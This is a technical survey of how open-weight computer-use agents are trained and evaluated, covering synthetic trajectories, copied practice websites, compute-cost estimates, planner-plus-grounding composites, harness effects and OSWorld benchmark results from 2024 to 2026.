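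Fara-7B's training trajectories were generated by models, without human recordings. Given a web page, a language model proposed a task, such as booking two cinema tickets. One agent then planned the work while another operated the browser, and three model-based checkers decided whether to keep the result. Awadallah and colleagues measured the token use of 600 trajectories and calculated that each would cost $0.59 with OpenAI's o4-mini, $1.00 with GPT-5 and $1.08 with o3. At a dollar each, the full dataset would cost about $146,000.

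Machine-made trajectories weren't clearly cheaper than human ones, and they were shorter, averaging 6.9 steps against AgentNet's 18.6. But they were faster to produce. Microsoft's system completed about 600 trajectories an hour on 40 computers running four browsers each. At that rate, it could have produced as many as AgentNet contains in under two days, including those its checkers would later reject.

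Many attempts never reached the training set:

| Kind of task | Attempts that passed the checkers | Average actions when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring pages from the ClueWeb22 web index | 43% | 5.1 |
| Restaurant bookings and orders | 31% | 23.0 |
| Shopping lists of 3 to 7 items | 21% | 50.6 |
| Hotels | 13% | 28.2 |
| Flights | 3% | 21.3 |
| Flights, with a browser-hosting service | 11% | 25.2 |

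If each attempt costs $1, an accepted page exploration costs about $2.30 and an accepted flight booking $9 to $33. The actual costs are probably lower, since many attempts crash early. The checkers' verdicts matched those of human judges 83.3% of the time, with a false positive rate of 16.7%, so some accepted trajectories record failed attempts.

### Websites built for practice

An agent in training can't safely send emails, buy things or log in to people's accounts on live websites, so Microsoft built six working imitations for Fara1.5, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. People first recorded themselves using a real site. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot then used the recordings to write a copy with its own database, and people reviewed the copy over three to five rounds until the buttons worked. After each attempt by the agent, software lists the changed database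 rows, and a language model judges whether they match what the task called for.

Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of new tasks on these six sites, while Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8%. Since Fara1.5 was trained on the same sites, a better test is whether training on a copy of a website improves results on the real one. Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four real websites, including GitHub and Apple's, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from them. Its success rate on the live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a version trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites.

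### Training on screens that never existed

Installing specialised software can be expensive too, especially when it needs a licence. *AutoGUIWorld*, from the Hunyuan AI Data Team at Tencent, avoids installing anything. An image generator draws a screenshot of, say, a Windows desktop with a spreadsheet open. A language model invents a task for that screen, plans the clicks and describes what each should change. The image generator then edits the screenshot to show the result of the first click, and edits each new picture to show the result of the next. Another model finds the coordinates of each target, and automatic checks remove faulty steps.

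This produced 79,266 training steps. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 33.0% to 40.8% on OSWorld and from 14.0% to 32.2% on ScienceBoard, a test with scientific software. The team has published the fine-tuned model, AGW-35B, on Hugging Face. When the same backbone was trained instead on 350,000 examples from AgentNet, it did worse than AGW-35B on all four task benchmarks, scoring 16.8% on ScienceBoard.

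The model evidently learns something from generated screens that carries over to real software, but these numbers probably overstate how much. The two runs used different settings at test time. The 33.0% starting score is also far below Alibaba's own figures for its mid-sized Qwen3.5 models, so some of the gain may come from the model adapting to the team's harness. Although 44% of the training steps came from Chrome, success on OSWorld's Chrome tasks dropped from 39.0% to 26.0%.

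In an automatic audit of 42,526 desktop steps with generated screens, 3.04% showed a result that didn't match the action, such as invented document text or a command with no effect. The team expects such errors to build up over longer tasks. Generated screens are also a poor fit for reinforcement learning that rewards real results, because there is no actual file for a script to inspect.

### Estimating the computing bill

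Most builders don't publish their processor-hours, but a standard rule gives a reasonable estimate. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore needs about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 50 billion tokens, as in UI-TARS, that is

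$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (50 \times 10^{9}) = 2.1 \times 10^{21}$$

A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, would need 5.25 million seconds, or about 1,460 hours. A server with eight of them would finish in just over a week. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per processor-hour, the run would cost between $2,900 and $5,800.

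OpenCUA's run times provide a check on the rule. For OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, the rule gives $1.26 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The training took 4,320 processor-hours on A100s, so each A100 must have averaged about $0.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. The figure is about $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ for OpenCUA-7B and $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ for OpenCUA-A3B, counting only the 3 billion parameters that OpenCUA-A3B uses at a time. These similar rates are about a quarter to a third of the A100's advertised maximum. At such rates, the 50-billion-token run would take about 6,500 processor-hours on A100s.

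At the same speed, OpenCUA-72B would have taken about 355,000 A100-hours, or a month on its 480 processors, and cost roughly $700,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Fara1.5 was much cheaper to train: even at $6 an hour for a B200, the final run cost about $18,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model and $46,000 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

Training the backbone costs far more than all of this. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 4 trillion tokens, starting from a language model that had already trained on about 18 trillion. For the 7-billion-parameter version, that is about 440 times the computing in the example above, or $1.3 million to $2.6 million at the same rates. People who download the weights don't pay for this training, and they can also start from a model that someone else has already adapted for computer use, as Salesforce did with GTA1.

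ShowUI is at the bottom of the range. A single pass over its data would take about three hours on one H100, assuming 1,300 visual tokens per example. Real training usually takes several passes and runs less efficiently, but a hobbyist could still afford it.

### What the estimate leaves out

The rule covers the language model but not the separate image encoder, which processes every screenshot. It also takes the number of tokens as given, although a wasteful training setup can inflate that number. If every step becomes its own training example with the last three screenshots, the model must process 144 images for a 49-step task. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a more efficient setup, in which each example covers five consecutive steps and overlaps the next by one step, reducing the total to 60 images.

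Failed and exploratory training runs can easily use more computing than the final one. Microsoft tried many mixtures of training data before choosing the recipe for Fara1.5, and each trial required more computing.

Practice machines matter mainly for reinforcement learning. If one simulated computer costs five cents an hour, a low assumption, running 10,000 of them costs $12,000 a day, which is more than the total cost of the 7-billion-parameter example. Alibaba also keeps over 100 physical phones because simulated ones don't reproduce the pop-ups, expired logins and permission requests of real apps.

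Paid teacher models can be the largest expense in building a small agent. Fara-7B's trajectories cost about $146,000, probably far more than the computing used to train on them. Salaries are an additional expense. *Fara-1.5* lists 15 authors, and one engineer's monthly pay could exceed the computing cost of Fara-7B's training run.

### Data, environments or computing

In OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues tested how much an agent improves as a small training set grows. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on different numbers of recordings and averaged its scores on three benchmarks. The average rose by 72% when they went from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings, and by 125% when they went from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and Mac recordings. Both results work out to an improvement of around 40% for each doubling of the data. Ubuntu recordings helped more on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, while Windows and Mac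 recordings helped more on the other two benchmarks.

Growth like that can't last, because scores can't exceed 100%. In Meituan's experiments with a stronger agent, fifty times as many samples brought only about three times the gain. A trajectory also costs only a dollar or two, and AgentNet is free. The amount of data is no longer the main obstacle to building a competent agent by imitation.

However, Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher model's score as a rough upper limit on what imitation can achieve. Fara1.5's teacher was GPT-5.4, the closed OpenAI model that produced its training trajectories. On Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, GPT-5.4 completed 83.4% of the tasks and Fara1.5-27B completed 72.3%.

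More computing still improves results. The three Fara1.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, trained on identical data and scored 57.3%, 63.4% and 72.3%. The largest needed two and a half times as many processor-hours as the middle one, an amount many companies and well-funded university groups could manage. Most academics could not do a 72-billion-parameter run on the scale of OpenCUA's unless a company lent them the machines.

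For the strongest agents, varied environments with reliable checkers now seem to be the scarcest resource. Awadallah and colleagues argue that variety in environments matters more than the volume of data. Their experiment with copied websites only partly supports this, because the copies added examples as well as variety. Qwen-UI-Agent provides more persuasive evidence. Alibaba can run 10,000 environments at once but has only about 10,000 validated tasks with checkers to use in them, even though AI agents write both the tasks and the checkers. Its researchers still find checkers slow to build and validate.

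Researchers can select training data for imitation without a checker that verifies whether each task succeeded. A vision-language model instead judges each step of a trajectory, and the useful steps go into the training set even if the task as a whole failed. Fine-tuning on these steps worked at least as well as fine-tuning on complete runs that had passed a checker. Online reinforcement learning still depends on checkers.

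## Pairing an open grounding model with a stronger planner

Builders who can't afford to train a complete agent can download a small model that is good at finding things on a screen and let a stronger model decide what to do. Agents built this way held the highest scores on OSWorld-Verified in the second half of 2025. Many relied on a closed planner from OpenAI, so an operator could match those scores only as long as OpenAI kept supplying it.

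### One step, divided between two models

GTA1, the open-weight grounding model from Salesforce, works with OpenAI's o3 as its planner. Suppose the list of file types is open in the earlier spreadsheet example. The planner receives the user's request, the current screenshot and a record of what it has done so far. It describes the screen, reviews its progress and writes one line of code, such as `agent.click('the "Text CSV" entry in the open list of file types', 1, 'left')`. The harness sends the quoted description and the screenshot to GTA1, which returns a point, say (1098, 655). The harness clicks there and sends the planner a new screenshot. If the planner chooses a keystroke instead, the harness carries it out without GTA1.

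GTA1 doesn't receive the user's request or the history, so the planner has to put everything that matters about the target into the description.

Many composites also have a part that checks the work. In Savarese and colleagues' harness, the planner writes eight proposals for each step, and a judge, which can be the same model, picks one before the agent acts, because the agent often can't undo an action. OS-Symphony, a composite from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, checks after each action. An auxiliary model compares the screenshots from before and after, along with a close-up of the area around the click, and reports whether the action worked.

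### o3 with and without a grounding model

Jedi is a grounding model from the University of Hong Kong and Salesforce. Xie, Deng and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-VL on 4 million new examples and released the weights and data (*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, 2025). Web pages contain few sliders, spreadsheet cells or desktop icons, so the team extracted icons from program files, generated working interface components with code, and exported application designs from Figma. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 30 hours on 64 H100 processors.

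Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the benchmark team's official results up to 7 August 2026. They include o3 on its own and with each of the two grounding models:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| o3 with GTA1-7B | – | 48.6% | 53.1% |

With Jedi, o3 completed more tasks in 15 steps than it did alone in 100. This is probably because o3 could plan much better than it could point, and pointing errors compound over a task. Over ten clicks, raising per-click accuracy from 80% to 97% would raise the chance of hitting every target from 11% to 74%. Each miss also uses up steps. This fits the table, where the score for o3 alone more than doubles between 15 and 100 steps, while the score for o3 with Jedi barely changes after 50.

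More than the grounding changed, though. Savarese and colleagues' planner could also call helper functions that write values straight into spreadsheet cells, select the text between two phrases, or open a program by name. They prompted the planner to prefer keyboard shortcuts, save each file before finishing and not repeat failed actions, and they included the machine's administrator password in the prompt. The official results list the GTA1 runs as using code and the Jedi run as not using it, so Jedi's 28-point gain is a better measure of what grounding adds, although prompts and software may have differed in that comparison too.

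The eight proposals raised GTA1's score with o3 on the original OSWorld only slightly, from 43.4% to 45.2% at 100 steps. The method also works without a separate planner. With 32 proposals per step, ByteDance's open agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B did better in 15 steps than it normally did in 100.

Once a composite has a reasonably good grounding model, a better planner usually helps more than better grounding. GTA1-7B finds 50.1% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro and Jedi-7B finds 39.5%, but composites using them scored almost the same on OSWorld-Verified. Replacing o3 with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the planner raised the score by about 8 points with either size of GTA1, while switching to the larger GTA1 added about 2 points with either planner. On WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, neither change made much difference.

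### Removing the manager and adding code

Agent S2, from the company Simular, divided the work further. A manager model split the task into subgoals and a worker model carried them out, using several specialised grounding methods to find the targets. Simular published the software, but Agent S2's best results used closed planners.

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the manager was still useful when GPT-5 did the planning. They removed the manager and let the worker revise its own plan at any point. Success on OSWorld rose from 48.8% to 57.9%, and the average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 19. They suggest that a recent model can keep track of a short plan without a manager, and that a manager's subgoals can go out of date as the screen changes.

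Their next version, Agent S3, also has a coding agent. When the worker judges that code would be quicker, such as to edit hundreds of cells, it passes the job to the coding agent, which writes and runs scripts until the job is done or it reaches its limit. It then returns a summary and a checklist so the worker can confirm the result on the screen. Agent S3 scored 62.6% and took 15 minutes per task, a large improvement on Agent S2, but OSWorld's human testers typically needed about two minutes.

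*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) was designed from the start to treat code and GUI actions as equal options. An orchestrator assigns each part of the task either to a programmer, which writes scripts, or to a GUI operator, which clicks and types. Each discards its history when it finishes its part, and the orchestrator receives only a summary and a final screenshot. The orchestrator is o3, the programmer is o4-mini, and the GUI operator is OpenAI's specialised computer-use model, all of which are closed OpenAI models. At 100 steps, CoAct-1 scored 59.9%, compared with 23.0% for o3 alone and 30.5% for the computer-use model alone. It averaged about ten steps per task.

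Agent S3's attempts at the same task vary, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran it ten times on each task and selected one attempt with a method called Behavior Judge. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. A second model then compares the ten accounts and chooses the best attempt. With GPT-5, this raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%. With five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, the score reached 72.6%. Scores for the best of ten attempts aren't comparable with scores for a single attempt.

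Ten attempts cost about $7 per task, excluding judging, compared with $0.72 for one. The method also needs a machine that can return to the same starting point before each attempt. This is difficult when actions have effects outside the machine, since ten attempts to order a book could place ten orders, but it is easy in a benchmark.

### Composites with only open weights

For an agent that nobody can switch off, the relevant question is how well a composite works when every model in it is open-weight.

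In *OS-SYMPHONY*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested both open and closed planners. Their orchestrator chooses the actions and can call three kinds of helper. One writes code. Another finds targets, using UI-TARS-1.5-7B for most controls and a text-recognition program, EasyOCR, for documents. The third uses a separate browser to look up how to do something in an unfamiliar program, then writes a short tutorial.

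A memory agent monitors the whole run. It keeps written summaries of every step but only the screenshots that mark real progress, and it reports to the orchestrator whether the work is on track, complete, impossible or going wrong. If the orchestrator is clicking at random or repeating itself, the memory agent can recommend looking for a tutorial.

In the open version, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B does everything except find the targets. The table shows results with a limit of 50 steps.

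| Planner | Harness | OSWorld-Verified | Planner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Model alone | 32.4% | Open |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Agent S3 | 40.1% | Open |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | OS-Symphony | 46.9% | Open |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | Model alone | 41.0% | Open |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OS-Symphony | 50.2% | Open |
| GPT-5-Mini | OS-Symphony | 58.1% | Closed |
| GPT-5 | OS-Symphony | 63.6% | Closed |

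An operator who lost access to GPT-5 and switched to the better Qwen3-VL model would therefore keep about four-fifths of the performance. The loss is greater on multi-application tasks, where the score falls from 54.9% to 31.2% with either Qwen3-VL model. Of the benchmark's tasks, these need the most planning and are the closest to sustained work.

The open harness added 14.5 points to the instruct model and 9.2 to the thinking model, but did not close the gap between Qwen3-VL and GPT-5. A better grounding model wouldn't have helped much either. When Yang, Jin and colleagues tried four open grounding models with Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, scores ranged only from 43.9% to 46.9%, and the smallest model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored highest. They think the choice of grounding model matters little because the coding agent handles much of the work that would otherwise need precise clicks.

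With GPT-5-Mini as the planner, OS-Symphony scored 58.1%. It scored 54.4% without the memory agent's feedback, 53.8% without the tutorials and 51.9% without either. Feedback based only on the last few steps was no better than none, so the benefit of the memory agent's feedback came from remembering the whole run. Using both the feedback and the tutorials raised the score by about six points but nearly doubled the number of tokens per task, from 471,000 to 900,000.

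### Gains from the harness alone

Official results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the software around a model can affect its score. Yutori lists four single-attempt agents that used this model with a limit of 100 steps, and their scores ranged from 66.0% to 76.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points, even though most of these scores are each based on a single run.

The harness seems to matter more on long tasks. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a Salesforce harness with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the set of 108 long workflows. Yang and colleagues argue that screenshots are a poor way to inspect the files and databases where a task's results end up. For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 could contain a formula or a typed number, and a screenshot can look the same either way.

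StateAct's main agent cannot use the mouse. It works with files and application data through code, and passes a job to a separate GUI agent only when it finds no other way, which happened in 28 of the 108 tasks. The harness also limits what each agent has to keep in context by starting every delegated job with a fresh context and storing the overall plan outside the conversation.

StateAct raised binary completion (the share of tasks finished entirely) from 20.6% to 26.9%, compared with the same model in a standard computer-use harness. It also raised the partial score, which gives credit for checkpoints reached, from 54.8% to 61.6%, and cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

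StateAct still depends on its GUI agent, even though the main agent rarely calls it. When the main agent had to operate the screen itself, its partial score fell from 61.6% to 51.3%. With only a shell and none of StateAct's other parts, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a partial score of 45.9%, well below its score in the standard harness.

StateAct also has an independent checker. Before the agent can finish, the checker inspects the saved result without seeing the agent's account of its work. In one run it found that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved. It is good at catching missing files and unsaved changes, and removing it lowered the partial score by four points. But it rarely catches a wrong value, because it tends to misread the source the same way the agent does. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined.

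In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested whether a better harness helps a wide range of models. They ran eight existing models on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't need the internet. In the baseline, the models could output several mouse and keyboard actions at once but could not run commands. OpenGCUA lets them write programs that mix clicks with shell commands and can choose the next action based on an earlier result. One program compared an email draft with a saved version and clicked "Send" only if they matched. The model also decides when to take a new screenshot and keeps its own list of unfinished work.

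The average partial score rose from 45.3 to 64.9 without any training. Binary completion improved for every model too.

| Model | Partial score, GUI only | Partial score, OpenGCUA | Binary completion, GUI only | Binary completion, OpenGCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1 | 75.7 | 36.6% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 70.1 | 29.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.1 | 67.0 | 22.0% | 31.7% |
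| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 64.0 | 17.1% | 28.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 15.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 38.9 | 60.5 | 14.2% | 27.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 64.9 | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 57.7 | 8.5% | 26.8% |

The weakest models gained the most, narrowing the gap between the best and worst partial scores from 39 points to 18. This matters for open agents because the companies behind GLM and DeepSeek have released the weights of many earlier models. Long after a developer has finished testing such a model, a harness like this could bring it much closer to the closed ones within days.

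Most of the gain came from ending a restriction. Zhou and colleagues also tested three of the models with intermediate versions of the harness:

| Model | GUI only | GUI and shell commands | Programs that combine both | Full OpenGCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |

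Shell access accounted for 60% to 77% of each model's improvement. These models could already write commands, so the GUI-only scores had understated what they could do with a computer. Programs that combine clicks and commands added five to seven points, and the remaining features added less than two. OpenGCUA also roughly halved the number of steps, but one step can now contain dozens of clicks, so the number of on-screen actions didn't necessarily halve.

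The benchmark machines were reserved for the agent and prepared in advance. Zhou and colleagues also tried four tasks on real Macs, such as filling in a PDF form and comparing hotels. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, and Qwen3.8-Max completed three. Qwen3.8-Max used about 19 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6 Astra but cost $1.49 per task, compared with $18.29. Four tasks are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest the improvement isn't limited to benchmark machines.

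### When one trained model does better

Pairing two models works best when one plans well, the other finds targets well and neither does both. It also lets a builder replace the planner without retraining anything. In July 2025, GTA1 with o3 as the planner scored 45.2% on OSWorld with 100 steps, while a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for computer use scored 42.9% with 200 steps.

Dividing the work has drawbacks, however. Some targets are hard to describe in words, such as the exact boundary of an area to select. Yang, Jin and colleagues found that details get lost between OS-Symphony's orchestrator and its grounding model, and they argue that solving this requires a model that both plans and points. Jedi, like GTA1, rarely declines an impossible request. Its 7-billion-parameter version declined only about 7% of the time, although Xie, Deng and colleagues had trained it on more than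 2.6 million examples of instructions that didn't match the screen.

Similar problems occur between a coding agent and a GUI agent. In some Agent S3 runs, the GUI agent didn't recognise the coding agent's changes and overwrote them.

Delays also add up, since each step may require a planner, a grounding model and a checker to run in turn. OS-Symphony is tens of times slower than a person. StateAct shows that a more complicated system can cost less, but its savings came largely from avoiding screenshots. Screenshots also use a lot of computing resources when a single model runs on an operator's own hardware. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that keeping more of them in the model's history can improve accuracy but always uses more tokens.

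A weak GUI agent can also limit a system with a strong planner. In StateAct, the Salesforce team replaced the GUI agent, normally Claude Opus 4.8, with SFR-CUA, an in-house model with 31 billion parameters. The partial score on OSWorld-Verified fell only slightly, from 81.9% to 81.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, it fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, well below the 54.8% that Claude had scored in the standard harness. The small model was sufficient for the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 included visual work that it couldn't do.

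Training can also improve the same backbone's results. With a limit of 50 steps, OS-Symphony raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's score from 41.0% to 50.2%, while EvoCUA, Meituan's trained version of the model, reached 56.7%. The trained agent needs only one model, and it worked entirely through the screen.

Newer models can both plan and ground, which removes much of the reason for a separate grounding model. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training one such model in rounds, with each version's weak areas determining the tasks for the next. In the official OSWorld-Verified results, H Company's open-weight Holo3-35B-A3B averaged 80.4% over two runs in April 2026. It worked from screenshots without running code and scored 17 points higher than GTA1 with GPT-5.

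Harnesses still improve the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that also let it use code. Another agent that combines a harness with code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, has the highest score on the list, 90.2%. The best single model, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%.

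## Measuring success on live operating systems, 2024 to 2026

When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks within 15 steps, and the students who tried them completed 72.36%. Two years later, Holo3-35B-A3B, a downloadable agent, completed 80.4% of the revised benchmark with a limit of 100 steps. The human figure comes from the original tasks, so the comparison with people is only approximate. Comparing each agent with the model it started from makes it clearer how much of the progress came from retrofits and how much from better backbones.

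### Official and self-reported scores

XLANG Lab publishes a list of OSWorld-Verified results obtained under common settings. Developers normally give the lab their agent's code to run. According to the benchmark's website by Xie and colleagues, a trusted institution can send its monitoring data and trajectories instead. Scores published after Yutori copied the list in August 2026, and many earlier ones, come from the model's own developer or from a competitor that ran the model for comparison.

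Developers' self-reported scores often agree with the official ones within a few points. Anthropic reported 61.4% for its closed Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the official score is 62.9%. H Company reported 77.8% for Holo3, and the official score is 80.4%.

Other differences between scores for the same model are too large to ignore. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an official score of 72.1% but scores 78.5% on Anthropic's revised harness, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. OpenCUA-72B has an official score of 45.0%, while *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.3% from its own test. Both Sonnet 4.6 scores come from the same trained model, so the software around it must account for most of the six-point difference.

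### The same models before and after

The official list includes three versions of OpenCUA and the backbone model each was built on. Wang and colleagues confirm the three pairings in the table below.

Gains in points are hard to compare between a backbone that starts at 4% and one that starts at 55%. It helps to ask what share of the backbone's failures the retrofit removed. If the backbone scores $b$ and the agent scores $r$, that share is

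$$\frac{r-b}{100-b}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed 95% of the tasks and OpenCUA-72B failed 55%, so training removed 40 of every 95 failures, or 42%.

| Agent and date | Backbone | Backbone's score | Agent's score | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO, July 2025 | Qwen2-VL-72B | 2.4% (Alibaba, original OSWorld) | 27.1% (official) | About 25% |
| OpenCUA-A3B, July 2025 | Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3% (official) | 17.7% (official) | 8% |
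| OpenCUA-32B, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9% (official) | 34.8% (official) | 32% |
| OpenCUA-72B, October 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% (official) | 45.0% (official) | 42% |
| EvoCUA-32B, January 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0% (Alibaba) | 56.7% (official, 50 steps) | 27% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B instruct, February 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 32.6% (Alibaba) | 56.5% (Alibaba) | 35% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B, April 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% (Alibaba) | 80.4% (official) | 57% |
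| CUA-Master-27B, November 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 54.6% (Yu and colleagues) | 80.2% (Yu and colleagues) | 56% |

The official scores are for runs of up to 100 steps unless marked otherwise, and every agent in the table has public weights. The July and October 2025 dates are when the official runs took place. ByteDance had already published UI-TARS-72B-DPO in January 2025.

Some papers give the Qwen2.5-VL models higher starting scores. Xue and colleagues list 5.9% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 8.8% for the 72-billion one, which matches the score Alibaba had reported on the original OSWorld. Using the 8.8% figure would reduce OpenCUA-72B's gain over the released model from 40 points to 36, which is still a rise from less than a tenth of the tasks to nearly half.

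### What the extra steps were worth

Training also made the models better at using extra steps. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 increased Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate from 4.4% to 5.0% and OpenCUA-72B's from 39.0% to 45.0%. Almost all of OpenCUA-72B's gain came by step 50. Wang and colleagues explain that most tasks need 15 to 50 actions, so the last 50 steps often go unused.

Closed models were already better at this in 2025, as the official results at three step limits show:

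| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.4% | – | 5.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

OpenCUA-72B trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by four points with 15 steps and by 18 points with 100 steps. Longer runs give an agent more chances to notice a mistake and recover. EvoCUA-32B came within 1.4 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50 steps. Xue and colleagues found that EvoCUA's progress slowed beyond 50 steps, which they attributed to a shortage of longer trajectories in its training data.

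OpenCUA-A3B scored 16.9% at 15 steps, 19.9% at 50 and 17.7% at 100. Each score comes from one run, so the drop between 50 and 100 steps may be chance. The gain over its backbone, Kimi-VL-A3B, was small at every step limit. Kimi-VL-A3B had a higher starting score than the Qwen2.5-VL models, and it uses only 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time. OpenCUA-A3B also received much less training than the larger versions. But OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B was trained on the same 27,804 trajectories and reached 23.1%, so the amount of data can't fully explain the small gain.

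### Retrofits in 2026

By January 2026 the backbones had improved so much that training them further for computer use added less. EvoCUA-32B scored 15.7 points higher than Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking with half the step budget. The 8-billion-parameter EvoCUA reached 46.1%, slightly more than OpenCUA-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the backbone of the smaller EvoCUA, scores 30.6% in Xue and colleagues' table and 33.9% in Alibaba's.

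Xu and colleagues report 43.5% for the smallest version of GUI-Owl-1.5, a 2-billion-parameter instruct model, against 17.0% for its backbone. The 43.5% is 16 points above the official score of UI-TARS-72B-DPO, which is 36 times as large. A model this small can run on an ordinary laptop. The 32-billion-parameter version officially scored 55.4% at 50 steps, close to the 56.5% that Alibaba reported.

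Holo3 was the largest single advance. H Company's 31 March announcement, *Holo3* (2026), attributes the whole gap between Holo3 and its backbone, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to the company's training. LLM Stats' *OSWorld-Verified* lists the backbone at 54.5%, a score from Alibaba. The gain is therefore 23 points by H Company's figure for Holo3 and 26 by the official one. A larger Holo3, with 122 billion parameters, scored 78.85%, only a point more than the small one. H Company did not release the larger model's weights with the announcement.

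The size of the gain depends on the starting score. The AutoGUIWorld team reports 33.0% for the same backbone, which would make the gain 47 points. That is unlikely, because Yu and colleagues ran the closely related Qwen3.5-27B themselves and got 54.6%, close to the 56.2% that LLM Stats lists for it.

CUA-Master-27B, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and other institutions, provides the best-controlled comparison of the year, because the same team ran it and its backbone with the same environments and actions. The backbone scored 54.6% and CUA-Master scored 80.2%. CUA-Master also averaged fewer steps per task, 19.0 compared with 32.2, although both took seven or eight minutes.

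Yu and colleagues took their first tasks from tutorial videos on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, searching for videos about more than 650 applications. Software cut the videos into separate tasks and reconstructed the clicks. A model then broke the tasks into reusable operations, such as sorting a table, and combined these into new tasks with checkers. The team fine-tuned CUA-Master on about 115,000 tasks, then used another 12,000 for reinforcement learning. They also had each version of the agent annotate data for the next, but the gains were limited. Stronger outside models made better annotators, so part of CUA-Master's ability may come from them.

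A second new family came from a Chinese company, Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, in the same month. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes three agents that operate the desktop by mouse and keyboard. They have 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and all are built on Qwen3.5 and have released weights. The company reports that the largest outscored Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on OSWorld-Verified, and that the 35-billion-parameter version also beat Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters (2.8 trillion).

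Alibaba's later releases have caught up with the retrofits. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B scored 61.4% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 81.2%, one point above CUA-Master. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, the family's flagship, in August 2026, four months after H Company released Holo3. By then, outsiders had already brought a Qwen3.5 model to roughly this level.

### Models released with computer use built in

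Developers trained other open-weight models to operate a screen before releasing them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% in January 2026, and its successor, K2.6, scored 73.1% in April. M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 75.2% in June. All three scores are official. According to Steel.dev, Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September without stating the step budget, the number of runs or the harness. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 80.8%.

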